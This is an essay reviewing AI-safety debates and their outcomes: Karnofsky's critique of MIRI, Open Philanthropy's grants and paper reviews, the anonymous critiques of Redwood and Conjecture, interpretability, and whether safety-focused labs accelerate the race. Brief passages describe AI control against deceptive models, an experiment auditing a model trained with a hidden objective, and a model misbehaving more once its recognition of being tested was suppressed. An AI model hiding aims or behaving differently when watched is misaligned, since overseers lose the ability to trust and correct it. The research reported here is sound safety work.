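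However, Karnofsky had raised the lack of endorsements and feedback in an interview with the institute's representatives in 2011, apparently in February, so he could have influenced the reforms. Muehlhauser did not credit him, and there are simpler explanations. New managers often make reforms, and a commenter who had worked with Wikimedia charities said that many nonprofits take years to become professional organisations.

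Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed in public about what had held the institute back. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements would have been impossible without more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many cost almost nothing. He had written the list of research problems in 16 hours, and much of the rest came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that spare money had let it keep paying Muehlhauser before anyone knew Muehlhauser would become director.

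One argument against the advice to withhold donations is that if donors had followed it a year earlier, the institute might have lost the person who fixed many of the faults Karnofsky listed.

The post prompted long public replies from both men, and it changed some readers' minds. One reader of Crowley's thread, who had often heard on LessWrong that people should donate to the institute, was "rather greatly persuaded". Another thought most of the complaints were already familiar on LessWrong.

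Karnofsky's role in the institute's turn towards research is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems as quickly as possible, that his colleagues were organising workshops, and that Paul Christiano was developing mathematics from a November 2012 workshop. These activities match the institute's stated goal much better than those Karnofsky had criticised. But the institute was already moving its rationality training into a separate organisation when he published, so he probably reinforced a change its managers wanted anyway.

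### Karnofsky's reversal

Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from being a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate of it. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

Karnofsky changed his mind most about endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong counter-arguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of seeming unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss it. He found the message of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* very similar to the institute's, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers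 would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. A conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that no field had the relevant expertise, and so the counter-arguments he had assumed experts held did not exist.

He also gave the tool-agent distinction much less weight, partly for a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program through trial, error and reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer, so a tool might not be transparent. His other reason was that he had not seen any AI researchers use his argument. That is weak evidence and a much worse reason than the technical one. It resembles the inference from experts' silence that he had just given up.

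Karnofsky's longer account was more moderate on feedback. He had studied the history of philanthropy and found more successes than he expected among projects that could not test themselves as they went along. He still thought that much of the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible, undervalued such tests. He also believed MIRI, as the institute was by then called, had improved its operations, especially its focus.

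The institute's replies do not seem to have been the main reason Karnofsky changed his mind, although it kept talking to him. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a discussion of whether donors should concentrate on the far future. He later cited that discussion as one reason he stopped associating MIRI's staff with the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of saving the world justifies a donation.

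Karnofsky's recantation does not by itself show that his original critique was wrong. He said that he was not certain, and he acknowledged that changes in his social circle had played a minor part. He also did not withdraw everything, since Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's research. But he supported his change of view on endorsements by citing a prediction that had clearly failed, so his original inference is not borne out. He denied that he had been careless in 2012, because it had taken new evidence to change his mind, and that seems fair.

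### The tool-agent dispute in 2026

When West asked the question in April 2023, Karnofsky's prediction looked rather good. The best-known AI systems answered questions and took few actions of their own. One respondent, JP Addison, thought both sides were "fairly wrong", because the systems were more general than believers in tools had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had assumed that so much general ability would require agency.

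Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed. He said that, unless people had coordinated to prevent more advanced systems, he would count himself very wrong if in five years the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions on their own or learn as they went.

By December 2026, with 16 months of Kokotajlo's five years left, the leading systems work as agents. They write and run code and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Kokotajlo can no longer fail the test he set. The writer Gwern Branwen had given the main reason for building agents in an earlier response to Karnofsky, which West quoted: an AI that acts is more economically valuable than one that only advises.

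Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool because existing software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky correctly replied that most software acts without a user's approval, but people mainly notice the programs that show them something. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program buys shares within microseconds. Karnofsky's prediction is more fairly described as "not borne out" than as undecided. Nobody has built an AGI as he defined it, but the most general systems have become less like tools as they have improved.

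Other parts of his case did better. The same language model can answer questions or act, depending on the software around it, so answering and acting are often separable. This offers little protection, though, because users will give a model the means to act if the lab does not, as another participant in West's discussion pointed out. Developers also gained years of experience with systems that mostly answered questions before they sold capable agents. That is closer to the experimental path Karnofsky wanted than to a theory completed before launch, although commercial pressure left developers less patient than he had hoped.

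It is still undecided whether a very powerful tool would be much safer than an agent, and whether Yudkowsky was right that it would not be much easier to make safe. His examples look dated in one respect, because he treated understanding what the user wants as one of the machine's unexplained, "magical" parts, and current models do this fairly well. But his deeper worry still applies, because a machine can understand what a user wants without pursuing it.

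The attribution column below concerns the institute's response. It does not cover Karnofsky's own change of mind.

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Response | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that maximises a "Friendly" goal would probably still cause disaster | Undecided | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
| The institute had published almost nothing on tools and agents | Borne out | Answered in words only | The post prompted the reply |
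| AGI will work as a tool by default | Not borne out | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
| Tools are much safer than agents | Undecided | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
| The scenario is too specific, and "Friendliness" will prove irrelevant | Partly borne out | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
| The institute explained its case poorly | Borne out | Changed a practice | Mostly under way already; the post prompted detailed replies |
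| It had few impressive endorsements | Borne out | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
| Missing endorsements were strong evidence against its case | Not borne out | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
| It lacked feedback, which made success unlikely | Partly borne out | Changed a practice | Began before the post; the 2011 interview may have helped |
| It had no good evidence of superior rationality | Borne out | Answered in words only | No change to explain |
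| Its activities did not serve its goals | Partly borne out | Changed strategy | Mainly new managers and existing plans; the post may have helped |
| The theft showed a major failure of controls | Borne out | Changed a practice | The reforms came before the post |

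## Checking claims that a research agenda will not work

In 2012 the Singularity Institute had done little technical research for Karnofsky to assess. By 2016 it had been renamed MIRI and had a mathematical research programme and a number of papers, and Karnofsky's staff at Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether the programme could work.

Claims that a research agenda will not work are hard to check because few people are qualified to judge them, and most of those people have a stake in the answer. MIRI's research didn't fit neatly into any academic subfield. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers understood its purpose, but they had a rival agenda. MIRI (2016) noted that all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on safety problems closer to ordinary machine learning, and that Open Philanthropy was interested in funding such work. Dario Amodei worked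 at OpenAI and Christopher Olah at Google Brain, while Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were at universities. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and was generally the most optimistic of the four about its work. He may have understood it better than the others or just liked it more, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

Academics with no stake had the opposite problem, since most had never thought about the question MIRI was trying to answer.

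### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI chose five recent papers or results for the review, all from agent foundations, its mathematical work on ideal reasoning agents. Four concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should give it a one-in-ten chance of being 5. The fifth concerned systems that reason about programs like themselves. Kurt Gödel's theorems limit what such a system can prove about its own reliability.

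Two advisers read each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of them from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, so it presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who spent about 100 hours on the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

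Both groups of reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy's staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

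That was a harsh judgement on an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the five results were not a fair sample of its work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid papers Christiano had worked on. The selection also left out a paper that MIRI had written for academic readers.

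The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced "transformative AI" within 20 years. Open Philanthropy used that term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Some of the published reviews show a difference in taste. One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to reading their other papers only casually. Another objected that MIRI's algorithms worked by listing every possible proof, which takes exponential time. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He considered a hopelessly slow method progress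 because the existing ideal theories of reasoning could not be run on any computer.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought he and the advisers disagreed mainly about two things. He thought making a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than they expected. He also thought basic research was more likely than they believed to influence which kind of powerful AI people built first. Expert reviews of individual papers can't settle either question.

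### MIRI's forecast of its own reviews

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the outside reviewers' verdicts. He gave a probability for each possible verdict, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not an important result |
| Asymptotic convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Not an important result |
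| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-producing reflection (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

The "good" column adds up to 0.63, so Soares expected slightly less than one of the four papers to get a good reception. One did, although he had given it only a 10% chance. His forecast was fairly accurate overall.

This accuracy doesn't show that the research was better than the reviewers thought, because MIRI expected them to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If reviewers dislike good and bad work of this kind equally often, their dislike gives a funder no reason to change its mind. But if they dislike half of the good work and 90% of the bad, a funder who starts at even odds should lower its estimate that the work is good to about 36%. MIRI was in effect arguing that the first case was closer to the truth.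 Any organisation could protect itself from criticism this way, so the argument is weak unless the organisation also names a test it could fail.

Soares gave a 70% chance that Christiano would regard the papers on coherence and convergence, taken together, as legitimate progress. Each described a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The first kept probabilities consistent with logic, so that those of claims that exclude each other never added up to more than 100%. The second learned from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits of pi. The simplest versions of the two methods did not work together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to the then unpublished fifth result, "logical induction". It describes a process that assigns prices to mathematical statements, like a betting market, and improves them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited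 profits while risking only a limited loss.

In 2017 a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation gave Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction, so the 2016 reviewers had probably underrated the two earlier papers as steps towards MIRI's goal. The new review did not affect their other doubt, which was whether that goal mattered for safety.

### Growing grants and a sceptical funder

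Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite the review. It credited MIRI with explaining early on the problem of giving machines suitable values, and hoped the grant would bring more researchers into the field and sustain an unusual approach. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

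In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than planned: logical induction had received a favourable review, and Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research after weighing its advisers' opinions.

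Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years. The 2020 grant was larger still, at $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. For both grants, Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in the past, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's total support for MIRI had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

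The largest grant paid more than seven times as much per year as the first, even though the funder's published opinion of the research had barely changed. This can be consistent, because a funder can support work that will probably fail, provided success would be valuable enough.

In 2017, Dewey wrote a long assessment of the part of MIRI's research called "highly reliable agent design". He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and other safety research stayed small. He lowered the figure to about 10% after allowing for other research. He had found no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system. If the approach would work on advanced machines, he expected at least some early results to be useful on current ones. He also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm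 against it, though he saw a weakness in this argument, since he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though it had won over few philosophers.

Dewey favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He gave this broad approach about a 75% chance of being more promising than MIRI's. A commenter worried that it looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Soares replied to Dewey that some early design decisions seem small but are very hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws.

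Even at 10%, Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of MIRI's work, because other funders were likely to neglect it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. His assessment therefore does much more to explain why the grants continued than why they became so large.

### The deep-learning condition after ten years

Half of the advisers' 20 years have now passed. Deep learning produced all of the most capable AI systems, including the agents that now do long software tasks. The advisers did not predict that deep learning would lead to transformative AI by 2036, but that outcome now looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

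Training on human examples and feedback has become a standard way for frontier labs to shape how their models behave. No frontier lab is known to rely on agent foundations for this. MIRI later reported that a separate, unpublished research programme had failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. The reviewers were right about which research would be useful on the systems of the following decade. But Soares's argument was about machines more intelligent than people, and it is not yet known whether methods that depend on human approval will keep such machines safe.

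MIRI replied to the 2016 review but did not change its work in response. It had announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016, before the review appeared, and it moved into policy more than seven years later.

### Anonymous critics of Redwood and Conjecture

Open Philanthropy's staff signed their judgement of MIRI and gave MIRI time to respond. Redwood Research and Conjecture also saw drafts of the criticism they received in 2023, but did not know who had written it. The series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Omega and covered organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. In the second instalment, Omega described itself as a technical safety researcher with over four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They believed that signing their criticism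 would be professionally unwise.

Omega estimated that Redwood had received just over $21 million, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy, and argued that it had produced too little for the money. Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers, and major conferences had accepted only two of its papers. Omega thought the better of Redwood's interpretability papers was no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers. Omega also blamed the lack of senior staff for changes of direction that had led to people losing their jobs.

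Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, soon objected to counting $20 million as the cost of the research, because about a third of it paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organisations. Omega had reported this split but seems to have ignored it in an important comparison. It said Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group with about $3 million a year, without producing 3.5 times as much. That ratio is right for $21 million spread over two years, but it falls to about 2.3 without the office money.

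A reader also pointed out that Redwood was not the best-funded nonprofit lab that Open Philanthropy had supported. The 2017 grant to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, was larger. The Omega author who replied had not known this and corrected the post, but Omega maintained that OpenAI was a poor comparison because it later took money from investors.

Omega's best example of wasted effort was a project to train a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. Redwood's researchers searched for prompts that made the model fail and trained it on those failures. They said they "fell well short" of their target. Omega called the failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make other AI systems resistant to deliberate attacks.

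Steinhardt, one of the four people who had advised on MIRI's papers, had also advised Redwood. He thought the team had chosen a good problem but had taken too long to see that its approach wasn't working, which it should have been able to do within one or two months. The delay was partly because the team didn't know the earlier research well, and it once spent weeks on a difficulty that researchers in the field already knew about. This supports Omega's complaint about experience. But Steinhardt also considered Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's technology chief, a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, and some of Omega's contributors raised their opinion of him in response.

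Steinhardt's broader objection was that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on. If each project has an independent one-in-ten chance of an important success, a competent team has a 53% chance of having none after six projects. Two years without an important success are therefore weak evidence against such a team. But a funder would see the same record from a bad team, so defenders of a risky programme need to give some positive reason to expect a success.

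The same argument came up over Conjecture, which had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and grown from four employees to at least 22. Omega thought all of Conjecture's published research combined fell below the standard of a workshop paper, and advised most people to work elsewhere. A reader objected that Conjecture had presented most of its posts as preliminary, and that outsiders needed very strong evidence before telling people not to join. Another reader asked why advice against an employer should need more evidence than advice in favour of one, which largely persuaded the first reader.

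Omega's harshest claims, about the honesty of Conjecture's chief executive and about working conditions at Redwood, relied partly on confidential sources. Outsiders can't check those parts, so they remain unresolved.

### The quarrel over anonymity

Conjecture called the article a "hit piece" and said most of it came from private discussions with people distributing grants in 2022. Omega answered that more than 90% came from public information and its own impressions, but removed two details that might have come from those discussions.

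Another forum user argued that anonymity could protect whistleblowers but that people accused of bad research or bad character had a right to know their accuser. This user proposed having a small panel of trusted people check anonymous critics' credentials and interests. The user posted the proposal from a throwaway account, which a reader took as evidence that the fear of speaking openly was real.

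Omega later wrote in *Omega's Shortform* that they regretted not explaining why they were writing the series, and suspected that readers would have been gentler with named critics. Anonymity did little harm to the claims about grants and publications, which readers could check and did correct. It matters much more when critics call research unimpressive, because readers then need to know whether the critics are experts and whether they compete with the organisation for grants.

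Redwood replied more humbly than Conjecture. Thomas agreed that Redwood had expanded too quickly, and said that Karnofsky and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had raised the same concern. Omega had also heard before publication that Redwood was changing who managed its researchers and how it dismissed people. The claim about expansion held up, but Omega can't take credit for reforms already under way. Redwood was also already leaving interpretability, and it later moved to "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to deceive its overseers.

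Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already written this publicly. It had changed its research programme in November 2022, months before Omega's article. It said the rest of the article did not address its current plans, and offered to debate anyone in public.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. Many hoped this would reveal a dangerous plan that the model's behaviour concealed. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk and found most of them weak. He thought detecting deception this way was out of reach, that simpler methods would usually do the same jobs better, and that the subject was attracting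 too many of the field's new researchers. He also worried that it might help make AI more capable.

Segerie's claim about simpler methods is much easier to test than the claims about agent foundations, because researchers can give two methods the same task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published such a test in March 2025. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. If x is the list of numbers at some point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

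x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction that may correspond to a concept, and each f is the strength of that concept. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few concepts explain each piece of text.

The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Its simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in x by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The probe did better than detectors built on the autoencoder's concepts. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, although it did not call them useless.

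In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on safety problems where it could measure its progress. This wider change was in the direction Segerie had recommended.

Segerie's post was probably not the main cause of the 2025 decision. The team had continued to invest in the method after he wrote, and in 2024 it released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for other researchers. It attributed the decision to its own experiments and to parallel work. Researchers elsewhere had also recently found that sparse autoencoders did not reliably beat simple methods. Critics may have helped indirectly by making such comparisons more common. Another critic, Stephen Casper, had argued earlier in 2023 that interpretability researchers should test their tools against simpler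 methods on practical problems.

The DeepMind test also had a limit. Interpretability is most valuable if it can find things researchers did not know to look for, but a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and nobody has reliable examples of a kind of deception that no one has seen yet.

There is some evidence that interpretability can help find problems that are hard to detect from a model's behaviour alone. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using tools that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns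 associated with the model's recognition that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary behavioural tests would have had trouble showing how much its good behaviour depended on that recognition.

In 2026 interpretability is a useful part of safety testing, but researchers still can't inspect a frontier model's internals and certify that it has no hidden aims. Segerie was partly right. Simpler methods did better in an important comparison, and a leading team gave up its most ambitious goal, but interpretability has been more useful for auditing models than he expected. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If Anthropic meets that target, it will be strong evidence against Segerie's claim that detecting deception this way is out of reach.

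## Checking claims that safety-minded labs speed up the race

A failed research agenda wastes money and some researchers' time. A company that builds powerful AI in the name of safety could do more harm, because its success might make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

The argument is that someone who fears powerful AI founds or funds a lab so that careful people will help build it. The lab has to stay near the front, since rivals and governments largely ignore a company with weak models. That takes billions of dollars, and investors expect products in return. Rivals see a stronger competitor and speed up too. Everyone reaches dangerous AI sooner and has less time to check it, which gives the next worried person a reason to found another lab. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because DeepMind worried him, the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

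Ben Hoffman, a blogger and former housemate of Paul Christiano, made this argument in 2017 in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. While DeepMind had a comfortable lead, he wrote, it could stop and check its work. With OpenAI close behind, each company might skip safety steps for fear that the other was about to do the same. Hoffman thought it more likely that neither company was working on anything relevant to superhuman AI. In that case, OpenAI would instead do harm by drawing money and talented people away from groups such as MIRI.

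### The case for a careful lab at the front

Dario Amodei's defence assumes that many companies and countries can build powerful AI. He argues that the risk then depends on how they build it, so a careful company can lower the risk for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods, and rivals can copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

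The two sides disagree mostly about quantities. Suppose a lab brings dangerous AI forward by *t* years, and each extra year of preparation would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by *r* percentage points. Suppose also that the lab's methods and example lower that chance by *s* points. The lab makes the world safer only if

s > r × t

If each extra year before advanced AI arrives lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, a lab that brings it forward by 18 months has to lower the risk by more than 3 points through its other effects to justify itself. Defenders think the lab barely speeds up AI, because it was coming anyway. Critics think the lab speeds it up a lot and does little to lower the risk. Nobody has measured the speedup, the lab's effect on risk, or how much an extra year would help.

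### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

The best-documented test of this strategy is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy's staff instead proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years and a board seat for Karnofsky. He and another director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

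Open Philanthropy's staff expected most of the benefit of the grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than the money. They thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups that worked only on safety. That was a good forecast, but in their published reasoning they did not address the possibility that the grant would speed up AI.

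In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat in return for its endorsement. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some people concluded that the seat was cheap, but Hoffman reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else. He expected that within a year, donors who wanted to reduce AI risk would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to put their resources.

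One commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed an endorsement. Another pointed out that having a billion dollars pledged is not the same as having the money, and that $30 million might be a large share of OpenAI's available cash. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant was substantially enlarging an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

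The second commenter was right about the cash. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent about $31.6 million in total. One year's payment of $10 million was just under a third of that. "A quarter" is a rounded figure, but if the true share was between 22.5% and 27.5%, the payment was still between 28% and 35% of the year's spending.

The $30 million grant soon became small compared with OpenAI's other funding. It equalled 3% of Microsoft's 2019 investment and 0.3% of the $10 billion Microsoft invested in 2023. At the 2017 rate of spending, the grant would have paid for about one year of OpenAI's work, and other donors might have provided some of that money without it. The grant probably hastened the arrival of dangerous AI directly by months at most.

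The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Many people who worried about AI risk went to work at OpenAI in those years, and some of them made its models more capable. But OpenAI also attracted such people by employing Christiano and Amodei, so the grant wasn't solely responsible.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, all else equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also said the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He seems to have counted it among Open Philanthropy's better grants, although the transcript of that sentence is garbled.

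Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave a safety-minded funder a vote at a formative time. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This directly addressed the argument that safety-minded labs speed up the race. Karnofsky was a director by then, but the public evidence doesn't show whether he played any part in the promise. He was also a director in 2019, when OpenAI accepted Microsoft's investment, which tied it more closely to the race.

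Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year and voted with three other directors to remove Altman in November 2023. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and the main investor could undo the decision.

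Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years of whether its involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become a force for safety. If its staff carried out the review, they do not seem to have published it.

Hoffman's record is mixed. As he claimed, OpenAI became a close competitor to DeepMind and made the race more intense. His suspicion that its work would be irrelevant to superhuman AI now looks wrong. He also feared that groups such as MIRI would find it harder to raise money, but Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much larger grants in the three years after he wrote. It is unclear whether OpenAI has made humanity less safe overall, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

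### How Anthropic reached the front

Before he founded Anthropic, Amodei helped speed up the development of language models as one of the leaders of OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which would give it a lead over less careful rivals. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

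Anthropic was more cautious at first. It trained an early version of its model Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research. In March 2023, it wrote that it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Several people who spoke to Amodei in those years, including Gwern Branwen in October 2022, believed that Anthropic would not release anything better than its rivals already had. Anthropic does not seem to have published such a promise, so critics who accuse it of breaking one rely on people's memories of private conversations.

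In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic reported. Critics took this as the end of Anthropic's restraint. Some of them argued that its founders had been accelerating AI since their time at OpenAI, and that no safety research they had done since could make up for it.

Critics who said that a careful lab would end up pushing the frontier were right about Anthropic, whose models are now among the most capable in the world. In April 2026, the company disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Two months later, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote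 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

### What would have happened without them

A lab that pushes the frontier may not bring dangerous AI much closer, because another company might have reached the same point soon afterwards. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed since 2015 without OpenAI or Anthropic, but there is some evidence on whether they sped it up.

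Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company had built powerful models of its own by 2022. Chinese developers have come close to the leading American labs. This suggests that the technology was within reach of several companies, but it doesn't show when one of them would have gone first. According to Hao, Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. She concludes that no other company in Silicon Valley or China was ready to spend so much on scaling before then. If she is right, OpenAI brought the boom forward, perhaps by years.

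Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 was a small natural experiment, since OpenAI released ChatGPT within months. Defenders can fairly say that one lab gains the world very little time by waiting alone. But OpenAI was also founded as a safety-minded lab, so the case is weaker evidence of what an ordinary company would have done.

The timing of the acceleration also matters. If OpenAI brought every stage of AI forward by two years, researchers still have as long as before between the first models worth studying and the first truly dangerous ones. They lose more if competition shortens that interval. In both cases, governments have fewer years to pass laws and negotiate treaties. Safety researchers may therefore have lost less time to the early scaling of GPT-3 than they are losing to the race in 2026.

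On the other hand, rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic has since weakened that policy. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to Amodei, the White House then advocated similar steps for the whole industry in an agreement with AI companies. These examples of a race to the top show that companies adopt each other's procedures, but not yet that the procedures reduce the risk by much.

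The evidence partly supports the claim that safety-minded labs speed up AI. The case is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, which released its first product after the AI boom had started. It is unclear whether either company has made a catastrophe more likely overall.

### Four calls for restraint

If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. Four public statements between 2023 and 2026 addressed this idea or the danger that motivates it.

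| Date | What the signers wanted | Support from the heads of frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | None, although Musk signed |
| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction, with no restrictions on AI | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | None had signed by the end of that month |
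| July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development if it becomes necessary | Amodei signed; Altman backed the idea |

More than 1,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but no frontier lab paused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Two months later, he warned that the race was becoming "a vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023).

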